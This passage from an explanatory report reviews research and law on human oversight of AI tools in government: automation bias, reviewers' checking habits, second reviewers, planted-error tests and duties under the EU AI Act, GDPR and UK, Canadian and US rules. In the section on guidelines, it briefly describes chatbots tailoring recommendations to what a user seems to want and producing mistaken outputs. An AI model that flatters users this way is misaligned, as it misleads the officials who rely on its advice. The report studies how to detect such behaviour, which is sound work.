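All three measures reduced over-reliance in this task, but people who saw highlighting or implicit answers also seemed to reject more good advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed (p = 0.04). This was one of twelve such comparisons across the two tasks, so the improvement may well be due to chance. No measure improved the ratio in the jar task. Implicit answers made people ignore more advice in that task, both good and bad, perhaps because they had to finish a calculation to find out what the tool recommended.

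No group gave significantly more accurate final answers than the group that received plain advice. Across all the groups, accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36% to 46%. It would have reached 62% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the tool's. On the same questions, people's confidence also rose more after a wrong choice than after a right one. An agency therefore shouldn't use reviewers' confidence to decide which outputs get a second look.

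In their research review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they cover. In one study, the notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. The review separates scepticism, verification and reliance, because a person can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it without finding the error. Most studies measure only reliance, so they can't show which step failed.

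### Checking more without choosing better

The experiment in *Check the box!* measured checking separately. In it, 93 people, mostly students, each chose five of ten applicants for two jobs. Their dashboard overrated two unqualified applicants for each job and underrated a good one, which participants could discover by opening the detailed pages. One group read a warning that similar systems make errors. Another read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

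On the first job, the warned group opened about 15 of the most detailed pages on applicants' backgrounds, compared with 8 in the control group. Yet they chose no more of the suitable applicants, averaging 4.4 out of 5 for both jobs, while the control group averaged 4.1 and 4.5. These scores left little room for improvement, so the experiment could have missed a real benefit. The warned group also rated their own decisions more highly, so asking reviewers how well they are doing could mislead an agency.

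The message about responsibility did not change how people checked or what they chose. An earlier study found that people held responsible for their overall performance checked more and decided better. Other research suggests that responsibility helps when people answer for how they decide, but not when they answer only for the result. If so, asking reviewers to show which sources they opened should work better than telling them that they will take the blame for errors.

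### Why people skip the check

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans by researchers from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to a question about checking, 75% said they checked AI output at least sometimes. The most common method they described was comparing it with other sources, such as a web search.

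This self-reported figure sounds much better than the 9.8% of cited answers on which Ding and colleagues saw people check a citation. Both figures can be accurate, because someone who checks one answer in ten can honestly say they check "sometimes". An agency should therefore count checks rather than ask staff whether they make them.

Some people checked because they had seen the tool make mistakes, or because an error would embarrass them in front of a client. Others skipped checking because they had come to trust the tool, or because checking would use up the time they were trying to save. About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. People who rely on this habit will miss plausible errors, which matter most in a briefing.

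In a survey by Kelley and colleagues, respondents disliked general statements that AI makes mistakes and preferred instructions such as "Double-check for accuracy!". Several wanted to know how to check. The survey measured preferences, so it doesn't show whether the preferred wording leads to more checking.

### Showing evidence in place of an answer

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which people judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were accurate. An AI fact-checker could show them search results, quotations from web pages, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. The researchers tested nine versions of this help on 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was unsure.

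| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations only | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | about 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

Only the version that showed search results with quotations helped people when the AI was right without harming them when it was wrong. Irons and colleagues saw a similar contrast between source passages and a model's explanations. They relate it to older research on automation, which found that automating the search for information usually helps people, while automating the decision makes them worse at noticing errors.

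A tool can also offer more than one answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's top two answers to 122 questions it was unsure about. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right. On those it had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be chance, so it is unclear whether seeing two answers helps people catch the model's errors.

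People also have to read the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two documents beside each of eight claims that an AI had judged true or false, so nobody had to follow a link. Of 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong.

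Those figures did not differ significantly whether the AI explained its verdict, its uncertainty or neither. But people without an explanation were more likely to open all the documents (83%, against 55–57% with one). An explanation can therefore lead reviewers to read less of the evidence.

Every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. Participants could either use the verdict or choose "do more research", but they didn't have to do that research. An official with a full caseload would have to do it, and might accept more wrong verdicts to avoid the extra work.

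In pilot sessions, Warren and colleagues first asked participants whether each claim was true, and participants often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study reactions to the AI, so they changed the question to whether to use its verdict. An agency that wants its reviewers to read the evidence could ask "Is this claim true?" instead of "Do you accept this output?"

The benefit of showing people evidence may not last. When Jain and colleagues retested people from the same pool after they had practised, accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. On the doubtful sentences, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than giving them no help. If a display works for new staff, an agency therefore needs to test it again once those staff have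 experience.

### Asking for a judgement first

Earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues found that requiring an initial decision can reduce over-reliance, but this requirement doesn't eliminate it. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered before seeing any advice, and those who then got plain advice still switched to a wrong answer in 56% of the cases where the advice contradicted their own answer. Because everyone answered first, the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done if they had seen the advice straight away.

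### Training on real failures

Training seems to work best when people see what a tool gets wrong. *Check the box!* reviews studies of industrial control tasks in which people who met system errors during training relied on the system less afterwards. In another study, people who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than people who were only prompted to verify it. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which short descriptions of where an AI tended to fail helped people detect errors in three kinds of task.

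For a policy unit, such a description might be "this tool often drops exclusions from cost estimates". Somebody has to collect the tool's errors to write it, and check that it still holds whenever the supplier changes the model. The agency should also measure wrongful overrides before and after the course, in case staff have simply become more sceptical.

### Does a second reviewer help?

If two people each catch 70% of errors and work independently, together they catch 91%, because both miss an error only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested whether people in pairs work this independently. A team member may make less effort when someone else is also checking, which psychologists call social loafing.

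In each of two experiments, about 20 people worked alone to search images for rare targets, and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner searching after the other. Neither partner reduced their effort when the second couldn't see the first one's marks, but the second spent significantly less time searching when the marks were visible. Pairs still found more targets than individuals in both experiments.

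In an earlier study that Cymek cites, participants checked documents, which is closer to policy work. They spent less time on a document and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had already checked it. A senior official who signs off a briefing after a respected expert has reviewed it is in much the same position. A second reviewer should therefore finish before seeing the first reviewer's changes.

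Independent reviewers also add mistakes. If two reviewers each wrongly change 5% of correct outputs, and either can make a change alone, together they wrongly change 9.75%. The team needs a way to settle disagreements, such as a third opinion. Jain and colleagues used majority votes, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. This raised people's accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, a modest gain for more than five times the work.

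An agency can save reviewers' time by sending them only the doubtful outputs. In the same study, reviewers judged the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, about 15% of the total, and the AI's verdict stood for the rest. Overall accuracy was 91.3% when reviewers had the quotations, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off after seeing which values worked best, so the gain might be smaller on new material.

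### What "check the output" has to specify

In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in June 2026, Helming and Marsh object that organisations tell staff to check AI output without saying what to look for. They give the example of a chatbot asked for the best way to reduce traffic. One answer recommends charging drivers and another better public transport. Both are factually defensible, so a reviewer who checks only the facts would pass either, but the first treats "best" as most efficient and the second as fairest.

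| What staff need to know | What Helming and Marsh recommend |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | One named owner, who does the work with the chatbot |
| Who checks the owner? | A second named person |
| What should they look for? | Framing, missing interests and trade-offs, as well as facts |
| How can they find it? | Varied prompts, human experts and sources found without AI |
| What should the owner record? | What the chatbot contributed, what the owner accepted or doubted, and which alternatives they considered |
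| When should this happen? | In time planned for it, even under pressure |

The most practical method is a swap test, in which the owner repeats the question with a different audience or concern, such as small businesses instead of low-income commuters. If the recommendation changes, the chatbot may be tailoring its answer to what the owner seems to want. The owner can also attribute the same argument to a different source and check whether the chatbot's assessment changes. When several colleagues get similar answers from chatbots, they should treat this as a shared influence rather than independent agreement.

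The guidelines also describe two signs of rubber-stamping, which is formal approval without a real review. The approver can't name any alternative the team considered, and there is no record of what the owner accepted or rejected. In that case, the work should go back to the owner.

In a worked example in the guidelines, an official makes a simple first judgement before opening the chatbot, using the department's own files to list the people affected and the main trade-offs. A manager can later compare this list with the final briefing and ask what caused each change. These steps are untested advice, but a swap test takes only a few minutes.

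### Checking a sample in depth

An agency can have an expert take a random sample of finished outputs and trace every claim back to its source. This shows how many errors survive the normal review. Examining the tool's original outputs as well shows how often the tool is wrong before review.

Sampling prevents few errors. If an expert examines 50 outputs out of 1,000, about 95% of the wrong ones will go out unexamined. A small sample can also miss serious errors altogether. If 2% of outputs contain one, there is a 36% chance that a sample of 50 will include none of them. If the tool makes few errors, a sample will contain too few to show how well reviewers catch them, which is the reason for planting known errors.

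### The planted-error test

*Human review*, part of the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audit guidance on AI, suggests "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information to test whether reviewers' input is meaningful. The ICO also expects organisations to document the sampling method, the sample size and the error rate they will tolerate.

Suppose an agency mixes 40 known errors with 200 correct items in normal work. It could proceed as follows:

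1. Experts write errors like those the tool really makes, including false figures, dropped qualifications, unsupported citations and omissions.
2. Two experts independently confirm that the other 200 items are correct.
3. Someone outside the review team spreads the items over several weeks and keeps the list.
4. Reviewers know that the agency runs such tests, but not when or on which items.
5. The software stores each item before and after review.
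6. An expert scores the results, and counts an error as caught only if the reviewer corrected it or sent it back for that reason.

| | Items | Number | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that reviewers corrected | 40 | 26 | 65% | 50–78% |
| Correct items that reviewers made wrong | 200 | 10 | 5% | 3–9% |

The intervals show the range of long-run rates that fit these results reasonably well. The catch rate could be as low as half or higher than three-quarters. Halving the width of its interval would take about four times as many planted errors.

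By the earlier formula, review at these rates improves accuracy only if the tool is right less than about 93% of the time. Given the uncertainty in both rates, the true limit could be roughly 85% or 97%. If the tool is right 97% of the time, 30 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong. Reviewers would correct about 20 of these errors and introduce about 49, leaving 59 wrong outputs. Review could still be worthwhile if the corrected errors were much more serious than the new ones.

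The average catch rate can hide a weakness with one type of error. If 10 of the 40 errors were omissions and the other 30 were false statements, reviewers could have caught 2 of the omissions and 24 of the false statements. They would then be quite good at spotting false statements but poor at noticing omissions, although with only 10 omissions, the confidence interval for that catch rate would run from 6% to 51%.

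The test is a poor measure of individual reviewers. With ten reviewers, each would see about four planted errors. A reviewer who catches 65% of errors in the long run would catch all four 18% of the time, and one or none 13% of the time. An agency that ranked its staff on these scores would mostly be rewarding luck, and would give them a reason to hunt for planted errors instead of doing their normal work.

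Comparing two procedures requires a larger test. An agency would need about 140 planted errors for each procedure to distinguish reliably between one that catches 65% of errors and one that catches 80%.

### Keeping planted errors out of real decisions

The safest test items are copies of closed cases or old briefings, which can't affect anyone. They have to look like current work, so their dates and names need updating. If the agency plants errors in live material instead, it should keep the correct version and have the software block the altered one from leaving the review stage.

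As soon as a reviewer finishes an item, the software can replace it with the correct version and tell the reviewer about the error. At the end, the person with the list should account for all 40 errors and search for copies in emails and shared folders. The test should exclude urgent cases, because even a short delay could harm someone.

### Reviewers may miss more when errors are rare

In this test, at least one item in six is wrong. Errors may be much rarer in normal work, and people tend to miss rare things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also prone to this.

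According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who rarely find a target look at fewer objects, decide more quickly that nothing is there and become less willing to raise an alarm, so they also raise fewer false alarms. If reviewers of text behave similarly, a test with many errors would overstate both the catch rate and the wrongful override rate. The first makes review look more accurate and the second makes it look less accurate, so an agency can't tell in advance whether the test will overstate or understate accuracy overall.

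The studies used images, so their results may not apply to reading briefings. An agency can check by planting errors at a realistic rate. If 2% of items contain an error, a test with 40 errors needs 2,000 items, which might take a small team a year to review. As a compromise, the agency could run the concentrated test first, then plant a few errors each month and see whether the catch rate falls.

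Planting errors may not be enough to improve detection. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked added short bursts with many targets and immediate feedback, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that breast screening with inserted test images did not detect more cancers than having two people read each image. Planted errors are thus better supported as a way to measure review than as a replacement for a second reviewer.

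### When to redesign or withdraw the tool

An agency should set its limits before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to accept any result. It should also account for uncertainty. If it requires reviewers to catch at least 60% of serious errors, catching 26 out of 40 isn't enough, because the true rate could be as low as 50%. They would have to catch 31 for the whole confidence interval to lie above 60%.

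| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Reviewers miss mainly one kind of error | Add a separate check for it, such as an independent search for missing studies |
| Reviewers spoil many correct outputs | Show the source passages and give feedback on wrong changes |
| Review makes low-risk outputs less accurate | Have people review only the doubtful ones |
| Reviewers miss too many serious errors | Suspend the tool for those decisions and return to manual work |
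| The redesigned procedure fails the same test | Withdraw the tool from that task |

Returning to manual work requires staff who can still do it. The ICO recommends giving reviewers a manageable caseload, which is worth checking before any redesign. If reviewers catch a much smaller share of errors in busy weeks, an agency may catch more errors by hiring another reviewer than by changing the screen.

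### Does checking take more time than the tool saves?

Suppose an analyst needs 120 minutes to fill in a table with 60 entries by hand. With the tool, setup takes 10 minutes and correcting six errors takes another 30. At the average speeds in the experiment by Irons and colleagues (33 seconds per entry with source passages, 46 with the full article), the savings would be as follows.

| Checking arrangement | Checking time | Total time with the tool | Time saved |
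|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer with passages | 33 minutes | 73 minutes | 47 minutes |
| One reviewer with full articles | 46 minutes | 86 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Two reviewers with passages | 66 minutes | 106 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Two reviewers with full articles | 92 minutes | 132 minutes | None (12 minutes lost) |

The most thorough arrangement takes more time than it saves. It may still be right for a table that decides who gets housing, if the result is more accurate than a table made by hand. The handmade table needs checking too, so a fair comparison would add that time to the 120 minutes. The checking times are probably too low for policy work, because participants read short news articles and Irons and colleagues timed only the participants' correct judgements.

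Preparing the test would take about 43 hours, at 15 minutes per planted error and 5 minutes for each of two experts to confirm each correct item. The tool would have to fill in about 55 tables to save that much time, if one reviewer checks its output with source passages. That much preparation is reasonable for a tool that a department uses every day, but hard to justify for one that a small team uses twice a month. Teams that use the same tool for similar work could share the test items, though each would still have to test its own reviewers.

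## What do law and official guidance require of the human overseer?

The main laws on government AI mostly require agencies to involve a competent person, and mostly in decisions about individuals. None expressly requires an agency to test its reviewers with planted errors. A housing department might use one tool to rank applicants for council homes and another to compare three ways of building more homes. Most of the duties below apply to the first tool because it affects identifiable people. They usually don't apply to the second, even though it may affect far more people.

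| Rule | What it covers | Human role it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Uses on a high-risk list, including tools that only advise | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support |
| EU data protection law | Significant decisions about a person based solely on automated processing | Human intervention on request, where the law allows such decisions at all |
| UK data protection law | Significant decisions about a person with no meaningful human involvement | Human intervention on request |
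| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal administrative decisions that a tool makes or assists | A human final decision at the two highest impact levels |
| US federal guidance on high-impact AI | AI that is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety | Trained operators, oversight and accountability |

### Which public-sector tools are high-risk in the EU?

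Most duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act concern high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, many of them in government. They include assessing whether someone qualifies for essential benefits or services, helping to examine asylum and visa applications, estimating a person's risk of offending, selecting job applicants, marking exams, prioritising emergency calls, and helping judges to research and interpret the law. Comparing policy options is not on the list.

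Article 6(3) exempts a tool with a listed use from the duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. The provider (the organisation that develops the tool) decides whether the exemption applies. It has to document its reasoning and register the tool in an EU database, but it doesn't need an authority's agreement beforehand. The exemption does not cover tools that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate them.

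*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), a legal analysis from the universities of Oxford and Hagen, argues that one of the Act's grounds for exemption leaves a gap. This ground covers tools that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. An official may defer to such a tool anyway, and it is unclear how anyone could prove that the tool did not influence a decision. An exempt tool also escapes the Act's rules on human oversight, including the one on automation bias.

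### What the AI Act requires

The Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the tool.

| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logging of events |
| 13 | Provider | Tell deployers about the tool's accuracy and limits, and how to interpret its output |
| 14 | Provider | Design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively |
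| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers, monitor the tool, keep its logs for at least six months and inform the people it helps to judge |
| 27 | Public bodies and some companies | Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, including how oversight will work |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the tool's role in a significant decision to an affected person who asks |

Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand the tool's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the tool. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, particularly if the tool recommends decisions.

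The Act requires less logging than a reviewer would want for an audit trail. It lists minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for instance by their faces. For other tools, a log could show when the software ran without showing what the official checked. Logs kept for only six months may also be deleted before an appeal ends.

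The Act requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law may exempt police and border authorities. The evidence for independent second reviewers is fairly good, but the Act does not require them for decisions about benefits or asylum.

### When the duties start

Articles 12, 13, 14, 26 and 27 do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union amended the Act and postponed them.

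| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, and the duty to support staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency about AI-generated text |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk tools intended for public authorities |

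A high-risk tool already in use before December 2027 is generally exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly. For tools intended for public authorities, this exemption ends in 2030, so a benefits agency could run an unchanged tool for more than three more years before the oversight rules apply to it.

Technical standards were late, which is one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026. The first standard, on providers' quality management, appeared in October 2026. The others were still in development, so providers did not yet have an official standard for effective oversight.

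### What reaches policy analysts

Two of the Act's rules already apply to policy work. The first requires all deployers to support AI literacy, whatever the tool's risk. The original text required them to take measures to ensure, as far as possible, a sufficient level of literacy. The amended text requires only measures to support the development of literacy, and states that employers need not guarantee any particular level.

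The second rule, in Article 50, requires organisations to disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated. The duty doesn't apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A ministry that takes editorial responsibility for an AI-drafted policy paper can therefore publish it without the disclosure once an official has reviewed it. The Act doesn't specify how thorough the review must be, which gives the ministry a reason to count a quick read as a review.

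### Can a law require people to be aware of their own bias?

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias. They find no explanation in the Act's drafting history for naming only this bias. The choice may reflect a preference for human autonomy, since an official who wrongly rejects good advice keeps control of the decision, although that control doesn't help a person who loses a benefit as a result.

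Laux and Ruschemeier's main objection is that the Act makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the bias occurs in the deployer's office, where workload, training and management all affect it. A provider could formally comply by adding a warning to the manual. Article 26 requires deployers to supply training and support, and they argue that courts should read this as including measures against automation bias.

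Enforcing the duty would be hard. One wrongly accepted recommendation doesn't prove bias, because a careful reviewer can make the same mistake. A court would need to review many decisions, or hear from an expert who could examine the working conditions and the time stamps. If officials approved 40-page assessments in 20 seconds each, the time stamps would be strong evidence that they had not read them.

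Courts may also lack an agreed standard for deciding whether the overseer should have stepped in. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider treats a selection as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test. The employer might still consider it fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't rely on a fixed percentage.

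Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the duty changes as the evidence does. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement empirically could be the gold standard, but expect lawmakers to be reluctant to pay for it. For a tool in daily use, testing may cost less than feared, since the planted-error test described earlier would take about 43 hours to prepare.

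### When a score is itself the decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to public bodies. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented to it. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the result.

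The word "solely" seems to exclude any tool with a person at the end of the process. European regulators narrowed this exclusion by stating in their guidance that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice went further, holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman in Germany a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how scoring worked, but withheld the details as a trade secret and said its customers made the decisions. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, neither company would have had to explain it properly, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision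 and the lender did not know how the score was calculated.

The same reasoning could apply to a national agency that sends fraud scores to local councils, if the councils usually stop payments when a score is high. The agency could not avoid Article 22 by pointing out that a council officer signs each letter. The court did not define "strongly", however, and a high rate of agreement doesn't settle the question. A Spanish tool called VioGén rates the risk of domestic violence, and an outside audit found that police followed it in 95% of cases. They may have deferred to it, or it may usually have been right. (Separate EU rules govern police data, so the case only illustrates the difficulty.)

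In a second credit case, in February 2025, the court ruled that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach an automated decision about them. It also ruled that giving them a formula is not enough. A public body therefore needs to be able to get such an explanation from its supplier.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that complying with the AI Act would not guarantee compliance with the GDPR. An agency could train its overseers and warn them about automation bias, yet still base its decisions so heavily on the tool that Article 22 of the GDPR applies. Few court rulings address what makes human involvement meaningful, so the Dutch data protection authority's guide, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), also draws on research and the experience of the authority's staff.

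### The United Kingdom

The UK inherited Article 22 but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that test has to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

The Act also relaxed the general restriction, so organisations can now make significant decisions automatically in most cases, provided they inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

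Under both the UK and the EU rules, these particular safeguards don't apply if an official was meaningfully involved in the decision, so an agency has a reason to describe a weak check as a meaningful one. In the dispute over its immigration tool, for instance, the Home Office stresses that staff can reject any recommendation, but the legal test depends on what staff do in practice.

A separate policy, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, requires central government departments to publish a record of each tool that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions with a public effect. This can include software that shapes policy. The template has fields for how the tool fits into the decision, what information it gives officials, what people decide and review, what training they get, and how someone can appeal. A completed record shows that a department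 has a review step, but it does not have to include how often reviewers catch the tool's errors.

### Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments. Its definition of an automated decision system includes technology that assists an official's judgement as well as technology that replaces it. A department therefore can't avoid the directive by having an official sign off on the system's output, though this might be enough to avoid a rule about "solely" automated decisions.

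Before using a system, the department completes a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publishes the result. The answers place the system at one of four levels, based on how serious and how reversible its effects could be. At levels I and II, the system can decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specified points and make the final decision. The directive also requires testing, monitoring, explanations and ways to challenge a decision.

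This graduated approach keeps reviewers from spending time on trivial cases. But it rests on the assumption that a human final decision makes a high-impact system safer, which depends on how often the reviewer catches the system's errors and how often they wrongly override it. The directive applies to administrative decisions, which affect someone's rights, privileges or interests, so it would not normally apply to a tool that ranks options for a new policy.

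### United States federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on high-impact AI in April 2025, as memorandum M-25-21. Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

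For these uses, agencies must test the AI before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train and assess its operators, provide human oversight and accountability, offer a way to appeal where appropriate, and seek feedback from users and the public. They had until April 2026 to adopt these practices and must stop any use that does not comply, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant a written waiver.

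The definition includes effects on human health and safety, so it could in principle cover a policy choice, such as a limit on a pollutant, if an AI analysis were a principal basis for it. An agency whose scientists did their own analysis could reasonably say that the AI analysis was not a principal basis. The memorandum therefore relies on agencies to be candid about how much a tool contributed.

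### Agencies have to give reasons for their policies

The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 applies more directly to policy analysis. It allows courts to set aside a federal agency's action if the action is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Act does not mention AI and applies however the agency did its analysis.

In the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), a federal agency had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, then repealed the rule because manufacturers planned to fit belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court found the repeal arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags instead. An agency has to examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made."

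This matters for the errors that reviewers of AI summaries find hardest to notice. If a tool leaves out an obvious alternative and no analyst restores it, the agency may have failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. Agencies must also respond to significant public comments on a proposed rule. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court paused an air-pollution plan because the environmental agency had probably not adequately answered one line of objection. A tool that sorts 50,000 comments into themes could hide such an objection in a large category.

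Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), courts also judge an agency on the reasons it gave when it acted. An official therefore can't defend an unexplained decision with a justification that a language model writes after someone sues. The judge who blocked the teenage-pregnancy grant rules did not have to decide whether AI had written the rules' citations.

The law doesn't require anyone to verify every sentence. Courts disregard harmless errors, so one invented reference on a side issue might not invalidate a rule. They also review only final actions challenged by someone with the right to sue, and most internal briefings never reach them. In practice, though, when analysis will support a regulation, officials should check the claims on which the choice rests and keep evidence that they did.

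### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that the evidence suggests they can't.

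He also argues that these rules can do harm. When a government wants to use an inaccurate or controversial tool, a promise of human review makes the tool seem acceptable without correcting its faults. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition in some significant decisions if a person meaningfully reviews them. If the review doesn't work, the tool still harms people while giving them a false sense of security. The supplier and the agency can then blame the reviewer.

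Green proposes that agencies show, before adopting a tool, that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process and approve or reject it. This would shift the burden of proof from the official who reviews each output to the agency that chose the tool.

The first argument is too sweeping, because reviewers in some experiments did improve on a tool, especially when they had source passages or reviewed only doubtful outputs. But Green's proposal doesn't depend on it holding in every case. An agency still needs evidence about its own oversight arrangement if some arrangements work and others fail.

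The newer rules adopt part of his idea. Canada requires a published assessment before use, the US memorandum requires testing, and the AI Act will require many public bodies to assess effects on fundamental rights. None of them sets a minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch or gives the public a vote on ordinary tools.

Prior approval has weaknesses too. Evidence about one version of a model may not hold after the supplier updates it, and a public process for every summarising tool would take more effort than many of them deserve. Prior approval would also miss the chatbots that staff use without telling their employer. Full approval makes most sense for tools that affect people's rights or inform major policies, with further tests after significant updates. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* likewise argues for continuous, rigorous assessment of whether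 human control works, and warns that oversight without such assessment could leave people worse off.

### What oversight is for besides accuracy

One reason to have a human overseer, besides catching errors, is that an official can be held accountable for a decision in a way that software can't, even if the software is more accurate. Someone who loses a benefit can ask a named official to explain and defend the decision, and a tribunal can question that official.

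A human overseer can also learn facts that the tool didn't have. For example, a claimant might explain that an income record belongs to someone else with the same name. Most experiments on overseers don't measure this benefit because they give overseers the same facts as the tool. This benefit is also the best reason for the right to contest a decision, which lets the person affected present new facts.

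Someone needs the power to stop a tool that is going wrong. This should be a person who receives the complaints, override rates and test results for all cases, rather than a reviewer of single cases.

These purposes are good reasons to keep people involved, but they don't justify every kind of review. An agency can provide a fair hearing on appeal without first having an official glance at every output. The researcher Madeleine Elish argues that responsibility can also turn into scapegoating, where the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the system's reputation. She calls this a "moral crumple zone". Green's demand for evidence applies here too, because an agency can check whether appeals succeed when they should and whether anyone has ever used the power to stop the tool.

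### How much can a rule achieve?

Many oversight rules require a human to make the final decision, and clerks in Poland's job centres already did so when they used a system to profile unemployed people. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament had to specify in a statute what data the profiling used, rather than leave this to a minister. The legal challenge was not about how well clerks made their decisions, but it helped to end the system, which the government abandoned the following year.

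Sztandar-Sztanderska used mixed methods to study frontline staff in those centres, and the table below follows her four factors. Details from the EDPS's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) and other accounts of the same centres suggest what each factor might involve. The last column is an inference about what a rule could do.

| Factor | What happened in Poland | What a rule could require |
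|---|---|---|
| Policy | The profile determined what help a person could apply for | Exceptions for people who don't fit their profile |
| Organisation | Heavy workloads, and managers who discouraged changes | Time for review, and no penalty for justified overrides |
| Professionalism | Too little training | Training on the tool's known errors |
| Technology | Results that clerks found hard to assess | The reasons and data behind each result |

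Legislators can write most of these requirements into law, but inspectors can check some far more easily than others. They can verify a training certificate, but they will find no document recording a manager's hint that overrides cause trouble. The "authority" that Article 26 of the AI Act requires overseers to have will mean little in an office where staff are afraid to use it.

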